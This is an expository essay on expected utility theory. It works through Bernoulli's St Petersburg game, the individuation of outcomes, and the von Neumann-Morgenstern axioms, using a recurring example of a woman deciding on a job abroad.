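# How expected utility is derived from predicted outcomes, probabilities and preferences

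## What goes into an expected-utility calculation

Expected utility measures how good an option is for someone who is uncertain of its outcome. To calculate it, the person lists the option's possible outcomes and gives each one a number, its utility, which represents how strongly she prefers it. She then multiplies each utility by the probability of that outcome and adds up the products. According to expected utility theory, a rational person prefers the option with the highest total. Economists have also used the theory to predict people's actual choices. Many of those predictions fail, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes, but this does not settle whether people ought to maximize expected utility.

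### The parts of a decision problem

Suppose someone has the offer of a job abroad. She can take it or stay at home, and these two options are her acts. How the job turns out depends on things her choice does not settle, such as whether the post is what the employer described and whether the city suits her. Decision theorists call each way the world might be in these respects a state. An act and a state together produce an outcome, which a full description would specify in as much detail as she cares about. The philosopher Johanna Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, traces the standard layout of such problems, with acts as rows and states as columns, to the statistician Leonard Savage's work of 1954. For the job abroad it looks like this, with the probability of each state at the top and the utility of each outcome in the cells:

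| | Post and city both suit her (0.5) | Post suits her, city does not (0.3) | Neither suits her (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the job | it goes well: 1 | it goes moderately: 0.5 | lonely return: 0 |
| Stay at home | life as now: 0.6 | life as now: 0.6 | life as now: 0.6 |

Staying leads to the same outcome in every column, so its outcome is certain. Taking the job has three possible outcomes. The expected utility of an act *a* is

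EU(a) = Σ P(o given a) × u(o)

where *o* runs over the possible outcomes, P(o given a) is the probability of the outcome if she performs the act, u(o) is its utility, and Σ is the instruction to add up. For taking the job this gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.65. For staying it gives 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. Going wins, by a small margin.

The formula mentions outcomes and leaves out states, but the states are where the probabilities come from. To find the probability of an outcome given an act, one adds up the probabilities of all the states in which the act leads to it. In the table each outcome of going belongs to one state only, so there is nothing to add. If she could also end up returning lonely because the employer went bankrupt, that state would get its own column and its probability would join the 0.2. (Philosophers disagree about how to read "given a" when an act is evidence about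 the state without influencing it. Nothing of that kind happens here.)

The utilities represent her preferences, which need not be selfish. She may rank the successful job highest because she would enjoy it, or because the salary would pay for her parents' care. The expected utility of 0.65 places the whole uncertain prospect on the same scale as the outcomes, slightly above her life as it is now. The outcome she actually gets will have a utility of 1, 0.5 or 0.

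A small change in the inputs can eliminate this margin. If five percentage points of probability move from the good outcome to the lonely return, the expected utility of going falls to 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.6, the same as staying.

### Why a ranking is not enough

If the probabilities stay the same but she comes to think less of the moderate job, so that its utility falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the expected utility of going becomes 0.5 + 0.09 = 0.59. Staying now has the higher expected utility, even though she still ranks the four outcomes in the same order: the successful job, life at home, the moderate job, and the lonely return. That order alone is therefore not enough to determine which act she should prefer.

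To choose, she needs to know how far apart the outcomes are in utility as well as their order. If the best outcome has utility 1, the worst 0, staying *h*, and the moderate job *m*, with *m* below *h*, then the expected utility of going is 0.5 + 0.3*m*. Going wins whatever *m* is if *h* is below 0.5, and staying wins whatever *m* is if *h* is above about 0.71, because *m* is always less than *h*. In between, the answer depends on *m*. At *h* = 0.6, for example, going wins only if *m* is above one third.

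Measurement theorists describe this difference in terms of which changes to the numbers preserve their meaning. Narens (1981) defines an ordinal scale as one on which any strictly increasing transformation of the numbers works as well as the original, so only their order has meaning. On the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, for example, topaz is 8 and talc is 1 because topaz scratches talc, and any other numbers in the same order would record that equally well. If her utilities were ordinal, she could replace each with its square root. Their order would stay the same, but the expected utility of going would be about 0.71 and that of staying about 0.77, so a change of notation would have reversed the advice to go.

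An expected utility is a weighted average, and the order of two averages can flip when the underlying numbers are ordinal. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) recounts that the psychologist S. S. Stevens held that one should use only statistics that stay the same whichever legitimate set of numbers one picks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with an umbrella example. Rain has a probability of 0.6, and a walker gives 10 to staying dry without an umbrella, 5 to staying dry with one and 0 to getting wet. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it at home has 4. If the numbers are changed to 8, 4 and 2, which keeps the same order, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it at home has 4.4.

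Expected utility theory therefore normally requires an interval scale, on which ratios of differences have meaning but the zero and the unit are free choices. Temperature in Celsius is the usual comparison. The permitted changes have the form *u′* = *ru* + *s*, with *r* positive. For example, multiplying all her original utilities by 40 and adding 10 gives the four outcomes utilities of 50, 34, 30 and 10. Going then has an expected utility of 36 and staying 34, so going still wins. Any such change preserves the ranking of acts. Because the probabilities of an act's outcomes sum to 1, the new expected utility of each act *a* is *r* × EU(*a*) + *s*, with the same *r* and *s* for every act.

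The same rescaling shows which claims about her utilities are meaningful. The successful job has twice the utility of the moderate one in the original numbers (1 against 0.5) but not in the new ones (50 against 30), so "twice as good" depended on the choice of zero. In both versions, the step from life at home up to the successful job is four times the step from the moderate job up to life at home (0.4 against 0.1, then 16 against 4). Lowering the moderate job's utility to 0.3 represented a real change in her preferences because it reduced this ratio to 4:3, whereas multiplying by 40 left the ratio the same.

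An interval scale doesn't show how one person's utilities compare with another's, because the zero and unit can be chosen separately for each person. Even if her brother had the same four numbers, he might not mind a lonely return as much as she does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of two people who rank holidays the same way, though for one the options range from a living hell to a dream come true and for the other from bad to quite bad.

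### Bernoulli and the St Petersburg game

The idea that an outcome's worth needs its own number, separate from the money it pays, came out of gambling. In a survey also titled *Decision Theory*, the philosopher Lara Buchak credits the first formal theory to Blaise Pascal, who proposed in his correspondence with Pierre Fermat that each player in an interrupted game should take the expected amount of money from his stake. One reason to use this rule is that a gamble's average payout tends towards the expected amount over many repetitions. But in 1713 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli described a game for which the rule gives an absurd price. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, his version used a die, and Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician from Geneva, simplified it to a coin in 1728.

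The coin is tossed until it lands heads. The player wins 1 ducat if that happens on the first throw, 2 if on the second and 4 if on the third, with the prize doubling on each further throw. Each prize is twice as large as the one before but half as likely, so every throw adds half a ducat to the expected winnings. Because the number of throws has no limit, this total grows without bound. By Pascal's rule, a player should therefore pay any sum to play once. Nicolaus thought that any reasonable man would gladly sell his place for twenty ducats.

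His cousin Daniel Bernoulli published an answer in 1738 in the journal of the St Petersburg academy, which gave the game its name. Louise Sommer translated it into English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954). Bernoulli begins with a very poor man who has a lottery ticket that pays 20,000 ducats or nothing with equal chance. Its expected payout is 10,000 ducats, but Bernoulli thought the man would do well to sell it for 9,000, and a rich man would do well to buy it at that price. If both are right, the ticket's value must depend on who holds it. Bernoulli concluded that one should average the utility of the money, and that the utility of a sum depends on the circumstances of the person who gets it.

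He proposed that a small gain brings utility in proportion to its size and in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already has, so d*u* = *b* d*x*/*x*, where *x* is wealth and *b* is a constant. Summing these steps from a starting wealth *a* gives *u* = *b* log(*x*/*a*), so utility grows with the logarithm of wealth, and each doubling of wealth adds the same amount. Here are the first few terms of the game for a player who owns nothing else. The logarithms are to base 2, but the choice of base only sets the unit of utility.

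| First heads on throw | Probability | Prize (ducats) | Probability × prize | Utility of prize | Probability × utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 8 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.1875 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 16 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.125 |
| 6 | 1/64 | 32 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.078 |

The entries in the last column shrink toward 0, unlike those in the fourth, and their sum approaches 1, which is the utility of 2 ducats. So the game is worth 2 ducats to this player. Bernoulli calculated that it would be worth about 3 ducats to someone who already had ten, about 4 to someone with a hundred and about 6 to someone with a thousand.

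Cramer had reached a similar solution ten years earlier, using the square root of the money instead of the logarithm, which gives the game a price of about 2.9 ducats. Both functions rank larger sums above smaller ones. They give different prices because they space the sums differently, and spacing mattered in the same way in the example of the moderate job.

Bernoulli also applied his rule to ordinary business. A Petersburg merchant has goods in Amsterdam that would fetch 10,000 rubles at home, and five ships in a hundred are lost on the way. The expected loss is 500 rubles and the insurer wants 800, so anyone who buys the insurance loses 300 rubles on average. Both sides can still gain from the contract if outcomes are valued by the logarithm of wealth. The merchant should buy it if his other property comes to less than about 5,043 rubles, and an insurer can sensibly sell it if he owns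 more than about 14,243.

The logarithm does not fully resolve the paradox, because the expected utility is still infinite if the prizes grow fast enough. If the prize for heads on throw *n* is 2 to the power 2ⁿ ducats, its utility is 2ⁿ, so each throw adds 1 to the expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the modern version of the game with prizes stated in units of utility. Bernoulli himself allowed exceptions of another kind. A rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom may value the second sum more than a poorer man would.

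Later theory kept Bernoulli's distinction between an outcome and its worth to a particular person, but his logarithm was of little use beyond money. Buchak observes that his rule has everyone maximize the same function and does not cover outcomes other than sums of money. The woman with the job offer therefore has to supply the utility of a lonely return from abroad herself, and it is doubtful that she can tell by introspection alone that it is 0.5 rather than 0.3.

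### Two directions of derivation

"Deriving" expected utility can mean two different things. So far the derivation has run forwards, from given utilities and probabilities to the act the agent should prefer. Someone who is still deciding what to do needs this kind of derivation, and Thoma calls the theory action-guiding when people use it this way.

We can also work backwards from a person's preferences to her utilities or probabilities. Suppose a friend knows the probabilities and knows that the woman gives life at home a utility of 0.6, on a scale from the lonely return (0) to the successful job (1), but doesn't know *m*, the utility she gives the moderate outcome. The friend then learns that she prefers to go. If she maximizes expected utility, 0.5 + 0.3*m* must be more than 0.6, so *m* must be more than one third. If she were indifferent between going and staying, *m* would be exactly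 one third. Similarly, a friend who knew her utilities could learn something about her probabilities from her preference.

A single preference does not reveal both her utilities and her probabilities. If she stays, the reason may be that she gives the moderate job a utility of only 0.3. Or she may have the original utilities but be less optimistic about her chances, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, in which case going scores 0.55. She would stay in either case, so the friend would need to know her preferences among many other options to tell the two apart. Theorists have proved how much a sufficiently rich and orderly set of preferences can determine. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern did so in 1944 for utilities, using lotteries with known probabilities, and Savage did so in 1954 for utilities and probabilities together.

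Working backward from preferences to utilities avoids the problem that people cannot introspect their utilities precisely, but it has a drawback for someone who wants advice. If her only reason for setting the moderate job's utility above one third is that she prefers to go, then a calculation using that number only repeats her preference. The calculation can inform her only if she has another source for the utilities. They might come from her preferences among simpler options, such as a lottery between the best outcome and the worst, or, on the simulationist account, from how she responds when she imagines living through each outcome.

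## What counts as an outcome

Before the woman with the job offer can find the utility of "it goes moderately", she has to know what the phrase means. The phrase covers years in which she makes close friends at work and years in which she makes none, and she would not value these equally. An outcome has a single utility only if its description is full enough that no detail left out would change how much she wants it.

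### How full the description must be

Savage thought that an outcome should describe everything that might happen to the person. The philosopher James Joyce turned this into a test, which Thoma sets out. A description is too thin if the agent would strictly prefer the outcome with some further circumstance to the same outcome without it. "The job goes well" fails the test if the woman would rather have the good job with her parents healthy than with one of them ill. The exact amount of money can also matter. In Thoma's example of a choice about living on a boat for a year, each sum she might have to live on gives a different outcome.

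The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* states the same requirement as an equation. An act *a* together with a state *s* should entail the outcome *o*, and the outcome should have a uniform utility, so that u(*a* and *s*) = u(*o*). Once someone knows the outcome, learning which act or state led to it should make no difference to its value. If the woman would enjoy the job less after lying at the interview, then "a good job won by lying" is a separate outcome with a lower utility. An agent who cares about means as well as ends can therefore still maximize expected utility.

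### Savage's functions and Jeffrey's propositions

Decision theorists have two main ways of fitting such outcomes into a formal theory. *Objects of Choice* (Schwarz, 2020) compares them using an example in which a walker must decide whether to eat a berry from a shrub. The shrub seems to be a blueberry, but he gives some credence (degree of belief) to its being a tutsan, whose berries he takes to be poisonous.

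For Savage, an act is a function that assigns one outcome to each state. Eating a berry assigns a pleasant taste to the state in which the shrub is a blueberry, and poisoning to the state in which it is a tutsan. In the table, a pleasant taste has utility 1, poisoning −20 and walking on 0. Richard Jeffrey's rival theory, published in 1965, treats acts, states and outcomes all as propositions, which can be true or false. Performing an act makes a proposition true, and an outcome is the proposition formed by joining the act and the state with "and".

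| | Savage | Jeffrey |
|---|---|---|
| The act | the rule: blueberry → pleasant taste, tutsan → poisoning | "he eats a berry from the shrub" |
| Its outcomes | a pleasant taste; poisoning | "he eats and it is a blueberry"; "he eats and it is a tutsan" |
| What has a probability | states | acts, states and outcomes |
| What has a utility | outcomes | acts, states and outcomes |
| Expected utility of eating | P(blueberry) × 1 + P(tutsan) × (−20) | P(blueberry given he eats) × 1 + P(tutsan given he eats) × (−20) |

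If his credence in tutsan is 0.1 whether or not he eats, both formulas give 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, and he should walk on. The formulas can give different results when the probability of the state depends on the act. Thoma supposes that choosing to live on the boat somehow makes it more likely to be seaworthy. The plain probability that it is seaworthy is then too low for judging the year afloat, and Jeffrey's formula replaces it with the probability given that choice. Savage instead described the states so that no act affects how likely they are.

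The two theories also require different acts. To prove that preferences determine utilities and probabilities, Savage assumed that every outcome has a constant act, which brings it about in every state. Thoma points out that this requires an act that makes her very happy even if the apocalypse comes tomorrow. Constant acts become odder as outcomes are described more fully. If the walker's outcome is "enjoying a blueberry from this shrub", the constant act has to produce it even when the shrub is a tutsan. Jeffrey doesn't need constant acts, because his outcomes already include their states.

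The description of an act, unlike that of an outcome, must leave out anything the agent doesn't know. Schwarz considers what would follow if the walker's option were "he eats a blueberry". The probability of poisoning given that he eats a blueberry is close to zero, so the danger would barely affect the calculation. Eating could then have the highest expected utility even if the walker were almost sure that the shrub was a poisonous tutsan.

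### The parent's coin

A parent has one treat that cannot be divided and two children who would enjoy it equally. The parent doesn't mind which child gets it, but would rather toss a fair coin than simply give it to either of them. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2010) traces the example to the economists Peter Diamond (1967) and Mark Machina (1989).

If the outcomes are "the daughter gets the treat" and "the son gets the treat", each with a utility of 1, tossing a coin has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, the same as giving the treat to either child. Whatever the two utilities are, the expected utility of tossing is their average, so it can't be higher than the larger one. A parent who strictly prefers to toss is therefore not maximizing expected utility over these outcomes.

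The same conflict arises with things other than treats. In one of Fudenberg and Levine's illustrations, a person likes 8 for himself and 5 for someone else at least as much as 7 each. Now suppose a coin is tossed. On heads he gets 1,000 and the other person gets nothing, and on tails they get one of the two earlier divisions. He may well prefer 7 each on tails, since the other person has already run the risk of getting nothing. Expected utility theory rules out this switch, because heads adds the same amount to the expected utility of both gambles and so cannot affect which is better. Fudenberg and Levine found that five leading economic models of fairness all exclude such preferences if the models are extended to gambles by taking expected utilities. Yet people do seem to have these preferences. As evidence, Fudenberg and Levine cite several experiments and the practice of drafting soldiers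 by lottery.

The obvious reply is that "the son gets it after a fair toss" and "the son gets it" are different outcomes. Joyce's test requires the distinction, because the parent prefers one to the other. If the utility is 1.2 when a child gets the treat after a toss and 1 when a child gets it outright, then tossing has an expected utility of 1.2 and the parent's preference fits the theory. Including the toss in the outcome also explains why the parent can refuse when the losing child demands another one, since the winner would already be getting the treat after a fair toss and a second would add nothing.

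Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, explain the preference by the value of chances. On their hypothesis, half a chance of a good is worth more than half as much as the good itself, so giving two people half a chance each is worth more than giving the good to one and excluding the other. A theorist could accommodate this by including in each outcome its chance of occurring, or could keep the plain outcomes and give up the principle that two options are equally good if their outcomes are equally good in every state. Bradley and Stefánsson leave that choice open. Only the first approach keeps the expected-utility formula, but it lets the theorist redescribe outcomes after seeing the preference.

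### When two outcomes are different

The philosopher John Broome used the example of a man called Maurice to show where such redescription could lead (retold in Filipović, 2024, *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*). Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because it would be cowardly to stay when he could have gone climbing. His preferences form a circle and so violate transitivity, which requires that someone who prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* also prefer *x* to *z*. No utilities can represent them, because home would need a higher utility than Rome, Rome a higher utility than mountaineering, and mountaineering a higher utility than home.

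Maurice's reasons make sense, though, and his preferences are no longer circular if staying at home as a coward and staying at home without cowardice count as two different outcomes. He ranks home without cowardice first, then Rome, then mountaineering, and home as a coward last. Defenders of expected utility have similarly treated the Allais choices, a famous pair of choices between lotteries, by counting regret as part of an outcome.

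Filipović then describes an investor, Herb, who cares only about returns. He prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because of odd feelings about which share stands next to which. These circular preferences look irrational, but Herb can remove the circle too by saying that "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different outcomes. Any circle can be removed this way. If there is no limit on redescribing outcomes, transitivity rules out nothing, and a theory that requires only consistency has no content.

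Broome's rule was that two outcomes count as different when something about them would justify a preference between them, and as the same when nothing would. He also put this as a requirement that a rational person be indifferent between outcomes when nothing justifies preferring one. One may list "Fiat beside Renault" and "Fiat beside Volkswagen" separately, but a rational investor who wants only returns must be indifferent between them, which makes Herb's preferences circular again. Maurice passes this test if refusing the mountain really is cowardly, since cowardice makes staying at home worse. The parent also passes if a fair toss really affects how good the result is.

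Applying the rule requires judging which individual preferences are reasonable. Many decision theorists cannot accept such a judgement because they follow David Hume in thinking that only combinations of preferences can be irrational. Filipović argues that the judgement is also hard to make without circular reasoning. In his variation on the story, Maurice would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly doing so after turning down the real ones. Feeling silly makes staying at home a different outcome if it changes the outcome's value, but to find out whether it does, one must already know whether Maurice may reasonably distinguish between the outcomes.

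Other philosophers have looked for a limit that doesn't depend on such judgements. James Dreier would separate two outcomes whenever the agent actually has a strict preference between them in some circumstances, a test Thoma regards as equivalent to Joyce's. That rule is based on the agent's own concerns but allows almost any distinction between outcomes. Philip Pettit would separate them when they differ in a quality the agent cares about, where caring is more than having preferences over the outcomes. Filipović thinks that none of the attempts to limit redescription succeeds. He proposes to give up redescription and accept that transitivity is required in some kinds of choice but not others.

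Thoma sees the loss of content as a problem mainly for those who want the theory to provide advice or a standard of rationality. The threat to advice is smaller if the agent has some source of utilities besides the preference in question. The woman may split "life at home" into life as it was before the offer and life at home after turning the job down. But she must then assign the second outcome a utility, which should be lower than the first's only if refusing would trouble her. This is close to Pettit's rule, and it lets her discover that a distinction makes no difference to her. An observer who knows only her choices cannot check whether the distinction matters to her.

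Describing outcomes in great detail also makes it harder to derive utilities from preferences. Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, considers someone who finds neither a career in the army nor one in the church better than the other, but doesn't find them equally good either. If she is also offered the army career with $500 more in salary, she will rule out the lower-paid army career but not the church. She now ranks the church above the lower-paid army career, which she didn't do when those were her only options. A theorist could say that the army career is a different outcome when a better-paid one is available. But the proofs that derive utilities from preferences assume that any outcome can be a prize in any lottery, and an outcome that includes the list of alternatives cannot. Wedgwood considers this fatal to the view that utilities are only a way of describing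 preferences. The parent's coin raises a similar difficulty, because "the son gets it after a fair toss" cannot be a prize in a lottery that involves no fair toss.

### Small worlds

Nobody can list outcomes as fully as Joyce's test requires. Savage used the term "grand world" for a decision problem that specifies every possibility that might matter to the agent. In practice, people solve small worlds, in which each outcome groups together many finer ones, as in the table for the job abroad. Joyce holds that a small world is good enough to the extent that the agent has reason to believe she would reach the same answer in the grand world. Thoma adds that the saving in effort may justify a small world even when the agent expects the answers to differ, provided they are close.

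A coarse outcome groups together finer outcomes, any of which might occur, so its utility is already an expected utility. Suppose "it goes moderately" has probability 0.3 and covers two finer outcomes. If the post suits her but the city does not, she has a 0.6 chance of making friends at work and a 0.4 chance of making none.

| Finer outcome | Probability | Utility | Probability × utility |
|---|---|---|---|
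| Moderate job, friends at work | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.7 | 0.126 |
| Moderate job, no friends | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.024 |
| Both together | 0.30 | | 0.150 |

Splitting the coarse outcome leaves the expected utility of taking the job at 0.65, because the 0.5 she gave that outcome equals the weighted average of the utilities of its two versions, 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2. The outcome still contributes 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. If she had considered only the version with friends and given the coarse outcome 0.7, the expected utility of the job would have been 0.71. Considering only the version without friends and giving it 0.2 would have lowered the total to 0.56, and she would have stayed at home, which has a utility of 0.6.

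The coarse utility also depends on what she believes, so it can change even when she values friends, and every fully described future, exactly as before. If she hears that most of her future colleagues commute from another town, and her chance of making friends drops from 0.6 to 0.3, the moderate job's utility should fall to 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.35. The job as a whole then scores 0.605, barely above staying.

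The right average can also differ from one act to another, which causes a problem for Savage's theory in small worlds. Suppose the woman used the coarse outcome "living at home in two years' time". This means life as now if she stays, with utility 0.6, but the lonely return if she goes, with utility 0. Savage gives an outcome the same utility wherever it occurs, and no single number is right for both. A compromise of 0.3 would give staying an expected utility of 0.3 and going 0.71, and this large advantage for going would come entirely from how the outcome was described.

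In Jeffrey's theory, the utility of any proposition is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its parts, however one divides it up. "She stays and is living at home" and "she goes and is living at home" are separate propositions, so each has its own average. Joyce counts this independence from how a proposition is divided as a major advantage over Savage's theory, but Thoma notes that it holds only if the agent has assigned the correct utilities to coarsely described propositions.

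A split must also divide the old probability without adding to it. *Decisions under Ignorance* (2023) gives an example with two states for which the agent has no probabilities. One option has utilities 8 and 2 in these states, and the other has 1 and 7. If she gives both states the same probability, the first option wins by 5 to 4. But if she lists the second state twice and gives each of the three entries a probability of one third, the ranking reverses even though the options are the same. The first option then scores (8 + 2 + 2)/3 = 4 and the second scores (1 + 7 + 7)/3 = 5.

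### Outcomes the agent has not thought of

Some futures fit none of the descriptions on the agent's list. Perhaps it has never occurred to the woman that her employer might let her do the job from home after a year. She has no attitude to this possibility, which is different from giving it a credence of 0, and she would take it seriously if someone mentioned it. But the probabilities of the outcomes she did think of already add up to 1, so her calculation leaves no probability for it.

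Schwarz discusses a similar case in which an agent believes that she can do *A* or *B*, when in fact she can do *A* or *C*, and *C* has a higher expected utility than *A*. A theory of what is rational from her own point of view arguably should not tell her to do *C*. By the same standard, the woman is not irrational if she leaves out working from home, but the omission may make her figure of 0.65 inaccurate.

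Theories of awareness growth concern how an agent's attitudes should change when a new possibility comes to mind. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013 that the probabilities of the old possibilities should stay in the same ratios, a rule they called reverse Bayesianism. If the woman gives working from home a probability of 0.1, the probabilities of her three original outcomes shrink from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.45, 0.27 and 0.18. The new outcome may also be better than all the old ones. If its utility is 1.2, which an interval scale allows, the expected utility of taking the job rises to 0.45 + 0.135 + 0 + 0.12 = 0.705.

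She can't get the 0.1 from the rule, and keeping the old proportions is sometimes wrong. For example, if it occurs to her that employers exaggerate in advertisements, she should lower the chance that the post suits her relative to the chance that it doesn't.

She might also allow for surprises by adding a catch-all outcome, "something I have not thought of". Its utility would be an average over futures she cannot list, so she can only guess at it from how earlier surprises turned out. The guess matters less if both acts are equally open to surprise. If the catch-all has a probability of 0.1 for each act, going has an expected utility of 0.585 + 0.1*c* and staying has 0.54 + 0.1*d*, where *c* and *d* are the utilities of the unknown outcomes abroad and at home. Going still has the higher expected utility unless *d* exceeds *c* by 0.45 or more. If surprises are more likely abroad than at home,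 their utilities don't cancel out even when *c* and *d* are equal, so she needs to estimate how good or bad they would be.

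## Measuring the strength of preferences with lotteries

A person may be unable to tell by introspection whether the moderate job has a utility of 0.5 or 0.3, but still know which of two gambles she prefers. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that utilities can be derived from preferences of this kind. If her preferences among lotteries satisfy four axioms, then each outcome can be assigned a utility such that she prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher.

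A lottery yields given outcomes with given probabilities, such as a 0.7 chance of the successful job and a 0.3 chance of the lonely return. A guaranteed outcome counts as a lottery with one outcome. The probabilities are part of the lottery's description, so the theorem doesn't cover where the woman should get her probabilities for the job abroad.

### The four axioms

In the table, L ≿ M means that the agent likes lottery L at least as much as lottery M. L ≻ M means that she strictly prefers L, and L ∼ M means that she is indifferent between them. The expression *p*L + (1 − *p*)N means a lottery that gives L with probability *p* and N otherwise. The axioms follow the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

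| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | L ≿ M or M ≿ L | She can compare any two lotteries |
| Transitivity | If L ≿ M and M ≿ N, then L ≿ N | Her comparisons form a single order |
| Continuity | If L ≿ M and M ≿ N, then M ∼ *p*L + (1 − *p*)N for some *p* from 0 to 1 | Some mixture of a better and a worse lottery is level with anything between them |
| Independence | L ≿ M exactly when *p*L + (1 − *p*)N ≿ *p*M + (1 − *p*)N, for every *p* above 0 and up to 1 | Mixing both lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, never changes her preference |

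Wedgwood describes someone choosing between a career in the army and one in the church. He prefers neither career to the other, but he does not find them equally good either, so his preferences violate completeness. No pair of numbers can represent these preferences, since two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

Herb, the investor, has circular preferences, which violate transitivity and could let a trader exploit him. He holds Fiat shares and would pay a euro to exchange them for Volkswagen shares, which he prefers. He would then pay another euro to switch to Renault and a third to switch back to Fiat, leaving him with his original shares and three euros less. Decision theorists call such a series of trades a money pump, and some regard it as evidence that the preferences are inconsistent.

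Someone who thinks eternal life is infinitely valuable violates the continuity axiom. Suppose he prefers eternal life to a long happy life on earth, and the happy life to a short miserable one. He would take any chance of eternal life, however small, over the certainty of the happy life, even if he would otherwise get the miserable one. If the chance were zero, he would prefer the happy life. So no probability of eternal life makes him indifferent between the gamble and the happy life. People who say that no gain could justify a risk to their parents' lives seem to violate the axiom too, but most of them would drive their parents across town for a better dinner, even though the drive carries a small risk of a fatal crash.

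The parent with one treat violates independence, at least if the outcomes are only "the daughter gets it" and "the son gets it". The parent is indifferent between these outcomes, so by independence the parent should also be indifferent after each is mixed with an even chance that the son gets the treat. But the first mixture is the coin toss and the second gives the son the treat for certain, and the parent prefers the toss.

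The usual defence of independence is that a lottery never delivers two of its prizes together. A diner who prefers beer to wine may still prefer wine with cheese to beer with cheese, because she consumes the drink and the cheese at the same meal. But if a lottery leads to either L or N, she never gets both, so it is hard to see how N could affect the value of L.

The notation also assumes that a 0.5 chance of getting a ticket with a 0.4 chance of winning is the same lottery as a single 0.2 chance of winning. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, an essay on the foundations of utilitarianism, notes that the theorem needs such assumptions about complex prospects. They exclude a person who prefers two draws to one because they enjoy the suspense. Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged that their system could not express a separate utility of gambling.

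### The proof in outline

Suppose there are finitely many outcomes and the agent strictly prefers the best to the worst. (If she were indifferent between all of them, any constant utility function would represent her preferences.) Let G(*p*) be the gamble that gives the best outcome with probability *p* and the worst with probability 1 − *p*.

She must prefer whichever of two such gambles has the larger chance of the best outcome. To compare G(0.7) with G(0.4), imagine that one draw from a bag of ten balls settles both. Balls 1 to 4 give the best outcome in both gambles, and balls 8 to 10 give the worst. Balls 5 to 7 give the best outcome in G(0.7) but the worst in G(0.4). By independence, she can ignore the other balls, so she prefers G(0.7). The same reasoning works for any two probabilities.

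She ranks any outcome *x* somewhere from the worst to the best, so by continuity there is a probability *p* at which *x* ∼ G(*p*). This *p* is unique because she is never indifferent between gambles with different chances of the best outcome. We call G(*p*) the standard gamble for *x* and define the utility u(*x*) as *p*. The best outcome then has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0.

Next, consider a lottery L that gives outcomes *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ with probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ. By independence, we can replace *x*₁ with its standard gamble and leave the rest of L alone, and she will be indifferent to the change. We can do the same for *x*₂ and so on, and by transitivity she is indifferent between L and the lottery we end up with. All the prizes of that lottery are standard gambles, so only the best or the worst outcome can finally occur. The total chance of the best is

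*p*₁u(*x*₁) + *p*₂u(*x*₂) + … + *p*ₙu(*x*ₙ)

which is the expected utility of L. So L ∼ G(EU(L)). Every lottery is level with a gamble between the same two outcomes, and she prefers whichever gamble has the larger chance of the best one. Therefore L ≿ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M).

Conversely, if someone ranks lotteries by the expectation of some utility function, her preferences satisfy all four axioms. They satisfy independence, for example, because the mixtures in that axiom have expected utilities of *p*EU(L) + (1 − *p*)EU(N) and *p*EU(M) + (1 − *p*)EU(N), and the last term cancels when they are compared. Buchak points out that decision theorists can therefore state the same requirement either by telling people to maximize expected utility or by telling them to have preferences that obey the axioms, and then arguing about the axioms one by one.

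### Finding the 0.6 and the 0.5

The woman's best outcome is the successful job and her worst is the lonely return. To measure the utility of life at home, a friend asks whether she would exchange it for a gamble between those two, decided by drawing from a bag of a hundred balls. She would accept the gamble if 90 of the balls were winning ones, but not if only 30 were. When the friend tries numbers in between, the woman still accepts at 70 and refuses at 50. At 60 she doesn't mind either way, so life at home has a utility of 0.6.

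When asked the same questions about the moderate job, she is indifferent at 50 winning balls, so its utility is 0.5. This agrees with her ranking, since she needs more winning balls to give up staying home than to give up the moderate job. The friend can now replace every outcome of going abroad with its standard gamble.

| Outcome of taking the job | Probability | Chance of success in its standard gamble | Product |
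|---|---|---|---|
| It goes well | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| It goes moderately | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Lonely return | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.65 |

Taking the job is equivalent to drawing from a bag with 65 winning balls, and staying is equivalent to drawing from a bag with 60, so she should take the job. The friend never asked her whether she would take it, so this result does not just repeat her own preference.

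Real answers are less exact. Perhaps she is sure only that she would leave home for 65 winning balls but not for 55, and that she would give up the moderate job for 60 but not for 40. Staying then has a utility between 0.55 and 0.65, and going has an expected utility between 0.62 and 0.68. These ranges overlap, so her answers don't determine which option has the higher expected utility. Other ways of measuring utility may also produce different numbers for the same person.

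### Which other numbers would do

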